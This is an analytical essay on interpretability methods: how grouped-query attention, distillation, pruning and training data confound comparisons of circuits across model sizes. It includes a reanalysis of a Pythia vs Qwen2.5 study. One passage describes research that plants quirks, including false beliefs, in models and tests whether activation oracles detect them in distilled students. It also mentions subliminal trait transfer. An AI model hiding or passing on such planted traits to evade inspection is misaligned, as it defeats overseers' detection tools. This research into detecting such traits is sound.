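The brackets mean rounding down. With r = 8, heads 0 to 7 use the first key-value head, heads 8 to 15 use the second, and so on. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed the design in *GQA* (2023) as a middle way between multi-query attention, which has one group per layer, and MHA, which has as many groups as heads.

Each query head therefore keeps its own queries, attention pattern and output. Two heads in the same group can attend to different tokens, but if they attend to the same token, they get the same value from it and can differ only in how their output matrices transform it.

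Sharing also makes attention layers smaller. By the formulas in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026), a GQA layer has (1 + 1/r)/2 times as many parameters as an MHA layer with the same number and size of heads, or 56% as many for r = 8. To keep the parameter count constant, a developer has to add parameters elsewhere, such as in the MLP layers, so switching to GQA can also change the size of other layers.

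### What one ablation removes

Setting one value head to zero in a layer of Llama 2 removes five times as large a share of the layer's heads in the 70B model as in the 13B model. The 13B model has 40 heads per layer, each with its own values, so the output of one head becomes zero (2.5%). In the 70B model, 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so the outputs of eight heads become zero (12.5%). If the 70B model then does worse on some task, a researcher can't conclude that its mechanism depends on fewer heads.

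The table below repeats this calculation for other families, using the head counts in the developers' documents.

| Family | Query heads disabled by zeroing one value head | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 1 of 32, 1 of 40, 8 of 64 | 3%, 2.5%, 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B, 405B | 4 of 32, 8 of 64, 16 of 128 | 12.5% at every size |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | 2 of 8, 2 of 16, 2 of 32 | 25%, 12.5%, 6% |
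| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 7 of 14, 6 of 12, 7 of 28, 5 of 40 | 50%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% |

Ablating one key-value head removes a larger share of the attention heads in small Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models than in large ones, so mechanisms would seem to become more robust with size even if nothing else changed. Llama 2 has the opposite bias. Llama 3 is the easiest to work with, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists eight key-value heads at all three sizes. However, ablating one still disables four query heads in the 8B model and sixteen in the 405B.

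Interventions on a head's output avoid the problem. Oᵢ exists separately for every query head in both designs, so zeroing it removes one head from either model. For this reason, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches head outputs, replacing them with the outputs from another prompt. Interventions on queries or on one head's attention pattern are also comparable. *Attention Satisfies* (2023), a study of factual errors in Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, notes the 70B's GQA and argues that it does not affect the analysis, which uses only attention weights and the contributions of individual heads. That is correct about the unit of measurement, but training under GQA could still lead heads to divide up the work differently.

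Keys need more care because replacing a shared key changes the attention patterns of every head in the group. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that takes images as well as text, avoids this by recomputing the scores of a single query head with the replaced keys, while the other three heads in the group use the original keys. A researcher could do the same with values by recomputing one head's output from altered values and leaving the shared values unchanged.

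The result can also depend on the software. According to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, the interpretability library TransformerLens makes a separate copy of the key and value weights for each query head, so a researcher can patch query heads independently. Code that edits the shared originals affects the whole group. Two papers that both report ablating "head 7" could therefore have disabled different numbers of heads. Sharing also affects work on the weights themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) could cut out one head's weights directly in Llama 2 13B, but had to account for the shared key-value heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

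*A Implies B* (2024) looks for the circuit behind simple logical reasoning in Mistral-7B, where four query heads share each key-value head. Patching one query head may have little effect on the model's answer, because the other three in its group may do a similar job. The researchers therefore also patched whole groups of four and found groups that the single-head test had mostly missed.

Within a single GQA model, the key-value group can be a good unit of analysis. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models pick up a task from labelled examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model, three of the 72 key-value groups in layers 21 to 29 accounted for about half the effect of exchanging the labels, and one group in layer 24 accounted for a quarter. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) counts GQA as an advantage because Qwen2.5-VL-7B has only four sets of keys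 and values per layer to examine for its 28 query heads. But comparing three groups in one model with three heads in another is unfair. A fair comparison would disable the same number of query heads, or the same share of a layer, in both models.

### Benchmark scores with and without sharing

Developers adopted GQA because it makes models cheaper to run with little or no loss in performance. Ainslie and colleagues made their GQA model by converting T5 XXL, an MHA model from Google. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group, then continued pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps. With eight groups, the converted model performed nearly as well as the original on summarisation, translation and question answering, and ran nearly as fast as a model with multi-query attention. They had no GQA model of that size trained from scratch to compare it with. T5 also has a separate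 encoder, unlike Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

Touvron and colleagues later trained 30B models with MHA and GQA on 150 billion tokens each and found GQA comparable to MHA on most tasks. GQA scored 26.9 against 28.0 for MHA on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 5.3 against 4.9 on school mathematics problems. The GQA model also had wider MLP layers, so attention was not the only difference between the two. For *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team trained two versions of the 9B model, which averaged 50.3 with MHA and 50.8 with GQA over four benchmarks. The team chose GQA because it was faster and used fewer parameters.

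*Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison, covering models with several forms of attention at four scales, pretrained on 50 billion tokens and tested on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Scale | MHA heads | GQA query / key-value heads | MHA average (%) | GQA average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12 | 16 / 8 | 50.22 | 50.42 |
| 1.7B | 12 | 16 / 8 | 53.24 | 54.09 |
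| 4B | 20 | 32 / 8 | 56.68 | 56.90 |
| 8B mixture-of-experts, 1B active | 20 | 32 / 4 | 54.60 | 54.86 |

GQA is slightly ahead every time, although it also has more query heads. Cutting the key-value heads from eight to two lowered the score by about one point at 1.7B, so too much sharing hurts performance. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) likewise found that its results for several simplified attention designs held under both MHA and GQA, in 500-million-parameter models with matched parameter counts.

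Near-equal benchmark scores for MHA and GQA reveal very little about whether the models work the same way inside, because models can predict text equally well and still differ in their attention patterns. Sun and colleagues trained two 7B models that differed only in whether the MLP layers were gated. Both reached a perplexity of 10.1 (a measure of prediction error, lower being better), but they differed in their attention sinks. These are tokens, often the first in the text, that attract a great deal of attention whatever they mean. The sink ratio was 46.0% in the gated model and 69.3% in the other.

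### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh set out to show that attention matters more than size for how hard a model is to interpret. He compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, on three tasks:

- In the John-and-Mary task, he sampled 500 sentences per model and measured how much an ablation reduced the model's preference for the right name.
- In the induction task, a random sequence contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. The model should predict B. Attention heads that look back for the earlier A and copy what followed it are called induction heads.
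- In the factual recall task, the model completes statements such as "The capital of France is". He assembled 493 of these and tested each model twice, on the facts it knew and on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

For each task he ranked the heads, disabled them one after another and counted how many ablations it took to do 80% damage.

| Model | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
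|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in the text) | 1 (8 in the text) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Disabling the top head alone reduced the preference for the right name by 138% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 175% in the 1.5B and 90% in the 7B. A drop of more than 100% means that the model then preferred the wrong name. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its figure for that task is meaningless. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads, while multi-head attention spreads them over tens or hundreds. If so, large modern models would be easier to study than people assume, and monitoring tools built on their circuits would be more reliable.

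He also reports that Qwen2.5 circuits are more stable, since the top heads were the same for both sets of facts, while those of the two larger Pythia models changed. But the two sets overlap much more for Qwen2.5 than for those two Pythia models, so it is not surprising that its top heads stayed the same. The 230 facts that the Qwen2.5 models share make up 70% to 86% of what each one knows, while Pythia's 84 shared facts make up 32% of what the 1.4B knows and 24% of what the 6.9B knows. Pythia-160M, the one Pythia model whose two sets are nearly the same, also needed the same number of ablations on both.

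### Counting query heads instead

The biggest problem with the comparison is that an ablation disables one head in Pythia but appears to disable a whole key-value group in Qwen2.5. Each group contains half of a layer's heads at 0.5B and 1.5B and a quarter at 7B.

The lists of top heads support this reading. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer in two groups, heads 0 to 5 and heads 6 to 11. Its five most important heads for the names task are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer. In the 0.5B model they are heads 0 to 4 of the last layer, and in the 7B model they are heads 1 to 5 of the first. In all three models, the top five heads are neighbours in one group, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This pattern would be expected if disabling any member of a group disables all of them, because every member would then get about the same score.

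The top heads for factual recall are head 7 in the 0.5B, head 6 in the 1.5B and head 0 in the 7B. Each is the first head in its group, which would happen by chance about once in 300 tries. Venkatesh writes that ablating one key-value head ablates "an entire row of query heads simultaneously". He treats this as a property of GQA circuits, but it also results from the way the intervention works.

Counting query heads changes the results a lot. On the names task, the Pythia models reach 80% damage after five, two and three heads, while the single ablation in Qwen2.5 disables seven, six and seven. By this count, Pythia is, if anything, the more concentrated family. On the facts that each model knows, Pythia-6.9B breaks after four heads and Qwen2.5-7B after seven. The Qwen2.5 figures are upper limits because disabling a whole group can't show whether one head in it causes all the damage.

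The induction counts are harder to convert, because disabling a second head in a group that is already disabled has no further effect. Six ablations could have disabled anywhere from 6 to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 7 to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. How much each head attends to the right earlier token is better evidence on this task, because every query head has its own attention pattern in both designs. Venkatesh's heatmaps show high scores scattered across Pythia's layers, and fewer of them in Qwen2.5, mostly in bands of middle and late layers. He does not quantify this difference, but it does not depend on the unit of ablation.

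The shared facts are the strongest case left. Pythia-1.4B needs 50 ablations, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needs one, which disables six heads. Counted in heads, the difference is about eightfold rather than fiftyfold, which is still large. But it is unclear whether the six heads have much to do with facts. In both the 1.5B and the 7B, the key-value group that matters most for facts also matters most for names, and it is in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first, so disabling half of it might break the model. Venkatesh's control ablations did no damage, but he made them in other layers. A more useful control would check whether the model can still predict ordinary text without that group.

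The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training recipe, as Venkatesh grants. He gave the Pythia models plain sentences to complete and the Qwen2.5 models a question-and-answer format, and each family had its own set of shared facts. He considers GQA the simplest explanation for his results, but the unit of ablation is a simpler explanation for the names task. For the other two tasks, six models from two families are too few to separate the effect of GQA from the families' other differences.

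### The transition between 0.5B and 1.5B

The claimed "phase transition" is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it lies within Qwen2.5 and one ablation disables half a layer on both sides of it. Venkatesh found that the most important group for factual recall is in the fifth layer of the 0.5B model and in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. For the names task, the most important group moves from the last layer to the first.

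The evidence on the 0.5B model is inconsistent. The text says it takes eight ablations to cause 80% damage to factual recall, but the results table says one. If one is right, the number of ablations needed doesn't change with model size, only their location. Eight fits the paper's other figures better. The 0.5B model knows 267 of the 493 facts, or 54%. Disabling the whole first and fifth layers reduces this to 12.7%, which is about 77% damage if that is also a share of all 493 facts. Ablating a single group in the fifth layer is unlikely to do more damage than that.

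The unit problem would also produce a count of eight. The seven heads in the top group would tie for first place, so someone ablating heads in ranked order would reach a second group only at the eighth ablation. On that reading, the 0.5B model needs two groups and the larger models need one, which is a much smaller difference than eight to one.

There is a similar conflict over what caused the accuracy losses behind the claim, which jump from 36% at 0.5B to 97% at 1.5B. The table caption attributes them to disabling every attention head in the first layer, but the text attributes them to disabling a single key-value head. The difference hardly matters for the 1.5B, because he reports the same remaining accuracy (1.7%) when only one key-value head is disabled. It matters more for the 7B, where one key-value head covers only a quarter of the layer.

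Head size is another possible cause, which Venkatesh does not discuss. In Qwen2, which has the same head counts at these three sizes, head size doubles between 0.5B and 1.5B, so a change that depended on it would appear exactly where he places his transition.

Sun and colleagues show that head size can affect a model's internals when its other settings stay fixed. In their 7B models with 32 heads per layer, raising the head size from 64 to 128 increased the sink ratio from 37.7% to 46.0%. When they doubled the head size but halved the number of heads, keeping the total width the same, the ratio rose only from 44.1% to 46.0%. These effects are modest and concern a different quantity, and they don't come close to explaining a jump from 36% to 97%. They are still a reason to test head size before attributing the jump to parameter count. Training data is another possible cause.

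### The missing comparison

According to Venkatesh, training matched models with and without GQA and then comparing their circuits would isolate the effect of attention. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

The closest experiment is in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026), which compares several attention designs in models of about 128 million parameters with six heads per layer. It uses effective rank to measure how much the heads differ from one another. Effective rank was 82.4% with MHA and 78.4% with multi-query attention, where all six heads share one set of keys and values. Full sharing made the heads only a little more alike, so partial sharing under GQA might have an even smaller effect. But the models are tiny, and two models can have about equally diverse heads and still have quite different circuits.

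*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) gives some support to Venkatesh's conclusion. It studies a model with multi-head latent attention, another memory-saving design, in which all heads derive their keys and values from one compressed representation. The researchers detected five induction heads, all in the same layer, whereas earlier work on MHA models had found them spread over several layers. They suggest that the shared representation causes this clustering. They identified the heads by their attention patterns, so the finding does not depend on the unit of ablation. However, they had no matched MHA model for comparison, and five heads in one model could share a layer for many reasons.

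Ding and colleagues have already trained MHA and GQA versions at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on the same amount of text, which gives a small size ladder for each design. Running the John-and-Mary and induction tasks on all six models, with ablations at the head outputs, would test Venkatesh's claim far better than Pythia and Qwen2.5 can. The comparison would still need to allow for the differing numbers of query heads.

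The conversion method of Ainslie and colleagues would take less compute. Their larger T5 models needed only 5% of the original training steps, and GQA models already performed reasonably before any further training. A researcher could average the keys and values of an MHA model in groups, continue training briefly and look for the original circuits in the result. The experiment would show whether sharing disrupts existing circuits, but not which circuits form when a model trains with shared keys and values from the start, as Qwen2.5 did.

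## Experiments on distillation and pruning

As with grouped-query attention, developers have compared matched models trained with and without a teacher, but they published only the scores. Researchers who study the students' internals mostly lack such pairs. Several of their students also began with some of the teacher's weights, so a resemblance between the two models may come from those weights rather than from distillation.

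### The two training targets

Suppose a training text contains "The cat sat on the mat". For the last word, ordinary next-token training puts all the target probability on "mat". *Gemma 2* instead sets the target to the probability that the teacher model gives each word in the vocabulary.

| Word | Next-token target | Teacher's probability (distillation target) | Student's current probability |
|---|---|---|---|
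| mat | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| sofa | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| floor | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| moon | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Both losses are calculated by multiplying each word's target by −ln of the student's probability and adding the results for the four words. The next-token loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. The distillation loss is 0.50 × 0.92 for "mat" plus 0.50 × 1.61 for the other three words together, or 1.26. The two numbers are not comparable because the minimum next-token loss is zero, while the minimum distillation loss is 1.07, reached when the student matches the teacher exactly.

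How each loss changes the student matters more. A training step pushes each word's score in proportion to its target probability minus the student's current probability. Next-token training pushes "mat" up by 0.60 and each of the other words down by 0.20, although a cat is far more likely to sit on a sofa than on the moon. Distillation pushes "mat" and "sofa" up by 0.10 each, barely changes "floor" and pushes "moon" down by 0.19.

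Next-token training would eventually teach the student a similar distribution, because other texts put the cat on a sofa or the floor, but it needs many examples. A teacher provides the whole distribution at once. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher gives "sofa" too high a probability, the student will learn to do the same.

### Gemma 2 with and without a teacher

The Gemma Team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once distilled from a 7B teacher. Over three benchmarks, the model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 and the distilled one 67.7. The team estimates that 500 billion tokens is ten times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size, so the model trained from scratch had enough text by that standard.

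The team also measured perplexity at three smaller sizes, with the same 7B teacher.

| Model size | Trained from scratch | Distilled from a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

Distillation lowers perplexity by two points at every size. The distilled 400M model does as well as the 1B model trained from scratch, so distillation helps about as much as making the model two and a half times larger.

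The table shows how a size trend can mislead when only the largest model has no teacher, as in Gemma 2. If the 200M and 400M models were distilled and the 1B was not, their perplexities would be 21, 17 and 17. A researcher who didn't know which models were distilled would conclude that models stop improving at 400M, although perplexity keeps falling with size in both columns of the table. Distilling all three would lower each perplexity by two points without changing the trend, so a ladder like Gemma 3, where all four documented sizes had a teacher, has less of this problem.

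Gemma 2's benchmark scores fit the pattern. On the eight benchmarks where the team could compare Gemma 2 with Llama 3, the 2B, 9B and 27B models average 50.0, 70.2 and 74.4. The gain is 20 points from 2B to 9B and only 4 from 9B to 27B. Some of that flattening probably has other causes, since high scores leave less room to improve and the 27B model was trained on fewer tokens per parameter. The ablations don't show how much is due to the teacher, because their teacher was at least seven times larger than the models in the perplexity table, while the 27B is only about three times larger than the 9B and may have been a less useful teacher for it.

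The team also cites the improvement from Gemma 1 2B to Gemma 2 2B as confirmation that distillation works. The average rose from 44.0 to 50.0 with a similar amount of training text. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the matched pair because the two models also differ in architecture, including their form of attention.

Distilling the small models can distort how quantities inside the model appear to grow with size. Growth will look too flat for quantities that improve with general ability, and too steep for quantities that distillation makes worse.

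### Shared features and common descent

If two sizes learned from the same teacher, a feature they share may come from that teacher, so it is weaker evidence that language models converge on the feature independently. For example, studies that transfer features from Gemma 2 2B to 9B compare two students of the same teacher.

One could argue that distillation does little to weaken claims of convergence. A student starts from its own random weights and learns only from the teacher's output probabilities, which many different circuits could produce. On this argument, a student that ended up with the teacher's circuit would have developed it independently.

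I think the reply is partly right, but it depends on what the shared feature is.

Any model trained on enough text can learn its ordinary regularities, such as the fact that a repeated name is usually not the one to predict next. Two students may therefore share a feature for such a regularity with or without a teacher. If they share a feature that reflects one of the teacher's mistakes, they almost certainly got it from the teacher. Identical wrong answers on an exam are better evidence of copying than identical right ones for the same reason.

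Testing the reply directly would require students that started from random weights and learned only from a teacher's output probabilities. The published comparisons of teachers and students used other kinds of students.

| Student | Starting weights | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | random, as far as the documents show | the teacher's probabilities |
| DistilGPT-2 | every other layer of the teacher | the teacher's probabilities and ordinary text |
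| 96 students of models with planted quirks | a separately trained model of another family | the teacher's written answers |
| Nvidia's 4B versions of Llama 3.1 8B | the teacher, pruned | the teacher's probabilities |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | a larger Llama 3.1 model, pruned | the probabilities of two larger models, during pretraining |

### Circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and its student DistilGPT-2 has six. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares how the two models continue a number sequence hidden in filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams replaced the activations of one component at a time with averages from scrambled prompts. They kept the components whose replacement cut the model's preference for the right number over the last number it had seen by at least 20%. Then they matched teacher and student heads by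 what each one attends to.

| Role of the head | Teacher | Student | Damage in teacher | Damage in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detects numerals | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| moves the numeral to the last position | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| helps to find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |
| detects repeated items | layer 1, head 5 | none | 28% | – |

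In Haskins and Adams's comparison, all three matched heads have the same number in the teacher and the student. Head numbers are arbitrary, so with 12 heads per layer this would happen by chance about once in 1,700 tries. This suggests that the student's heads are the teacher's heads, copied over and trained further. That is a simpler explanation than Haskins and Adams's conclusion that students reorganise and compress the teacher's circuit and rely more heavily on fewer parts.

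*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it from every other layer of GPT-2. When the paper aligns the two models by relative depth, student layers 2, 3 and 4 match teacher layers 4, 7 and 9, the same layers as in the table. The initialisation may also explain the missing head, since GPT-2's layer 1 has no counterpart in that alignment and was probably not copied.

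Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested two other circuits. On the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. On a task where the model must complete "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, DistilGPT-2 came much closer to its teacher, with 87.3% accuracy against 94.0%. Head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2, with a mean correlation of 0.945.

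The paper describes this as the student actively moving a late mechanism into its shallower stack. But if layer 4 began as a copy of layer 9, the student did not have to move anything, and the high correlation shows that further training barely changed the head.

Copying layers from the teacher also weakens their explanation for the failure on names. They count 19 of the 24 heads in GPT-2's circuit as absent from the student because those heads are in layers 6 to 11. But a student built from every other layer must start with copies of some of those layers, at lower positions. Their search of the student's 20 most relevant components is better evidence, because it found none that attended to the right name as the teacher's heads do. So distillation can lose a circuit even when the student starts with part of it, and models with a shared origin may not share mechanisms.

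### How far the measurements can be trusted

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely a student's components match the teacher's, in both their activations and their importance to a task. DistilGPT-2 gets a high score, 0.918, on the John-and-Mary task even though it fails the task, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found. The averages and differences that Haskins and Adams report imply that GPT-2 favored the right name by 3.16 and DistilGPT-2 favored the wrong one by 0.54.

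The score also has a high baseline. GPT-2 and DistilBERT score 0.765 on number sequences, although they have different architectures and neither was distilled from the other. A score above 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a student computes the answer the way its teacher does, or even that it gets the right answer.

Students are more fragile than their teachers, but this could be because they are smaller rather than because they were distilled. On number sequences, disabling a component did on average 4.0 times as much damage in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2. The ratio was 2.7 for DistilBERT and its teacher, and 2.6 for a pruned 4B model and Llama 3.1 8B. DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as its teacher, and so half as many heads and MLP layers to share the work. A six-layer model trained from scratch might be just as fragile, and without that control a researcher can't separate the two causes.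 Distilled models in a size ladder create the same problem.

### Students that learned from written answers

*The Model Organism Lottery* comes closer to testing what passes through outputs alone, because no student shares weights with its teacher. Starting from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, the researchers used seven training methods to build 61 models with one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They then produced 96 students, each by training a clean model on answers from a teacher in the other family. The teachers were either the quirky models or models instructed to act out the quirk.

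The researchers chose different families to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through hidden signals in the text it writes. They also adjusted training so that each student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. Otherwise a quirk might be harder to find in a student only because it was weaker.

They then applied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who did not know the quirk identified it from the oracle's answers 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. The rate was 28.9% for students whose teachers were trained on example answers and 5.6% for students whose teachers were trained to prefer some answers over others. Three other methods, tested on some of the students, showed similar trends.

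This partly supports the reply to the common-descent argument. The students learned the teacher's behaviour but did not acquire whatever made the quirk easy to read in the teacher. The researchers suggest that direct training on unnatural text leaves a recognisable trace, which a student doesn't inherit because it sees the quirk only among the teacher's ordinary answers.

The result may not apply to Gemma 2's pretraining, for two reasons. The students learned from written answers, which carry far less information than the probability of every possible token. They were also fully trained before the experiment began, so most of their features were already in place. The experiment is closer to Gemma 2's post-training, where a larger model wrote most of the example answers.

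A direct test would take fairly little compute at the scale of the Gemma Team's smallest ablations. A researcher could train several 200M models from different random weights, half with a shared teacher and half without, and check whether the distilled models resemble the teacher and one another more than the undistilled ones do. The Gemma Team trained models of this kind but reported only their perplexity.

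### Pruned models

The main premise of the reply does not hold for pruned models, which start with the larger model's weights. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) describes an Nvidia recipe in which the developer trains only the largest model of a family from scratch and makes the others by pruning and distillation. Every smaller model in such a family descends from the largest, so size and descent cannot be separated.

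"LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice: The Minitron Approach" describes how Nvidia made two 4B models from Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia first trained the 8B model briefly on its own data, because it had no access to Meta's. For one 4B model, it ranked the MLP neurons and the channels of the residual stream by how active they were on 1,024 text samples, and removed the least active. For the other, it removed 16 consecutive layers. It then trained each pruned model on 94 billion tokens to match the 8B model's output probabilities.

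| | Llama 3.1 8B | 4B, narrower | 4B, fewer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Model width | 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| MLP width | 14,336 | 9,216 | 14,336 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |

The two 4B models have the same parent, the same training data and about the same number of parameters, but one scores more than twice as high as the other in mathematics. They would be useful for testing whether an internal property depends on depth or on width, which most size ladders change together.

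Haskins and Adams found that the version with fewer layers and Llama 3.1 8B were the closest match of any pair, at 0.978 on number sequences and 0.981 on factual questions. They suggest that a 4B model is already large enough for such a simple task. It is at least as likely that the pruned model inherited its behavior from the 8B, because it kept half of the 8B's layers and was then trained on less than 1% as many tokens as the 8B was in pretraining.

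Inherited weights make a large difference early in training. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that Nvidia pruned a 15B model to 8B and retrained it on about 1.8 billion tokens. One pruned version reached a validation loss of 2.155, while a randomly initialized model of the same size reached 3.953. But that is very little training, and a model can drift far from its starting weights over trillions of tokens.

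Sreenivas and colleagues also separated the effect of inherited weights from the effect of the teacher. They trained one model from random weights with a teacher, and others from pruned weights, either with a teacher or with ordinary next-token training. Pruned weights gave a much better start than random ones, and training with a teacher beat next-token training. They reported only how the loss fell during training. Looking for the parent's circuits in these models would show whether a student inherits them through its weights, the teacher's probabilities, or both.

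It is harder to judge how closely the small Llama 3.2 models resemble the 8B. Their model card lists up to 9 trillion pretraining tokens, nearly 100 times what Nvidia's 4B models were trained on after pruning. If Meta used most of those tokens after pruning, the small Llamas had much more room to change. They probably resemble the 8B less closely than Nvidia's models do, but they can't be assumed to be independent of it.

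### Emotion directions in Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) treats two such models as separate members of a family. Jeong gave 12 models short passages that evoke 21 emotions, such as "afraid" or "proud", and extracted a direction in the activations for each emotion. He then measured the similarity between the directions for every pair of emotions, which gives 210 similarities per model, and compared models by the rank correlation between their lists.

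Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest correlation, at 0.919. The correlation between their base versions was 0.910. The layer that best separated the emotions was also at a similar depth in both, 39% of the way through the 3B and 38% through the 8B. Jeong reads this as family identity persisting despite a 2.7-fold difference in size. He says the two models share an architectural lineage but were trained at different times on different data, and he does not mention pruning or distillation.

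Meta made the 3B by pruning the 8B, so inheritance would produce a high correlation between them. In Jeong's figures, the instruction-tuned 3B resembles the instruction-tuned 8B (0.919) as closely as it resembles its own base version (0.918).

His broader finding is better supported. The other nine pairs among the five families he considers mature have an average similarity of about 0.82, and some of them pair models from different developers, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. Most of the similarity between the two Llamas can therefore be explained without a common ancestor, and descent or family identity has to account for only the last tenth or so.

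Jeong suggests repeating the comparison in a family with more sizes, such as Qwen2.5, which would be a good test because Alibaba pretrained those models separately. If two Qwen2.5 sizes also correlated at about 0.92, a shared recipe and shared data would be enough to explain the Llama result. A correlation closer to 0.82 would suggest that the Llama result comes from descent.

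## Experiments on training data, context length and shared embeddings

Alibaba pretrained its dense Qwen2 models without a teacher, but the sizes still differ in training data, in advertised context limits and in whether their embeddings are tied. Researchers have trained matched models to study some of these differences, and in a few cases examined the models' internals as well as their benchmark scores.

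### How training text shapes facts and features

The number of times a model reads a fact affects how it represents that fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. They counted how often the two halves of each fact (such as France and Paris) appeared in the same stretch of training text. Then they tested whether a linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, approximates how the model handles each kind of fact. Here s is the model's internal vector for "France", o is its final vector for the answer, and W and b are the same matrix and vector for every country. If the approximation is good, a researcher can use it to edit s and make the model give a different answer.

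These edits worked at least 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs had appeared together often enough in the training data. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, 2,000 for the 6B model GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the model reached that count early or late in training. The evidence is correlational, and three models are too few to show that larger models need fewer examples.

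If the models in a size ladder saw unequal numbers of tokens, this frequency threshold could look like a size threshold. Suppose two names appear together once in every 2 billion tokens. If Google used the same mixture for all of Gemma 2, the 2B model saw the pair 1,000 times, the 9B 4,000 times and the 27B 6,500 times. With a threshold of 4,000, the fact would become linear at 9B even if size had no effect. The problem is smaller for the facts researchers usually test, because pairs like France and Paris must have appeared together far more often than this in any corpus of trillions of tokens.

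Merullo and colleagues also estimated how often a term appeared in a model's training data from how linearly the model represents the related facts. The estimates are approximate, but the method also worked on a model with different training data. Researchers could use it to look for differences between the undisclosed training data mixtures of two Gemma sizes.

Filtering training data for quality can change the features a model learns as well as the facts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads to detect toxic text. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher (95% confidence interval) with 25% forum text than with none, and more heads were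 especially good at detecting toxic text. The model with forum text had also trained on 28% more tokens, which could account for some of this small gain.

A toy experiment in the same paper suggests a mechanism. Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers to fit 12 features into a residual stream of four numbers, which forced the features' directions to overlap. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped with the others more than common features did, and the difference shrank as the feature became more frequent.

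For Qwen2, this means a probe for spam or abuse might work better on the 0.5B model than expected for its size, because Alibaba filtered that model's training text less strictly, so it probably contains more such material. Yang and colleagues compared a model trained on the less strictly filtered dataset with one trained on the more strictly filtered one, but they reported only that performance was similar. I found no experiment that trained the same architecture on each dataset and compared the resulting models' internals.

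### Circuits under different language mixtures

A model's broad organisation may be less sensitive to the training mixture than its individual features are. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They used cross-layer transcoders to find features and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages.

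In every mixture, features in the early and late layers tended to belong to one language, while features in the middle layers responded to several. A model trained with no English showed the same pattern. However, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew.

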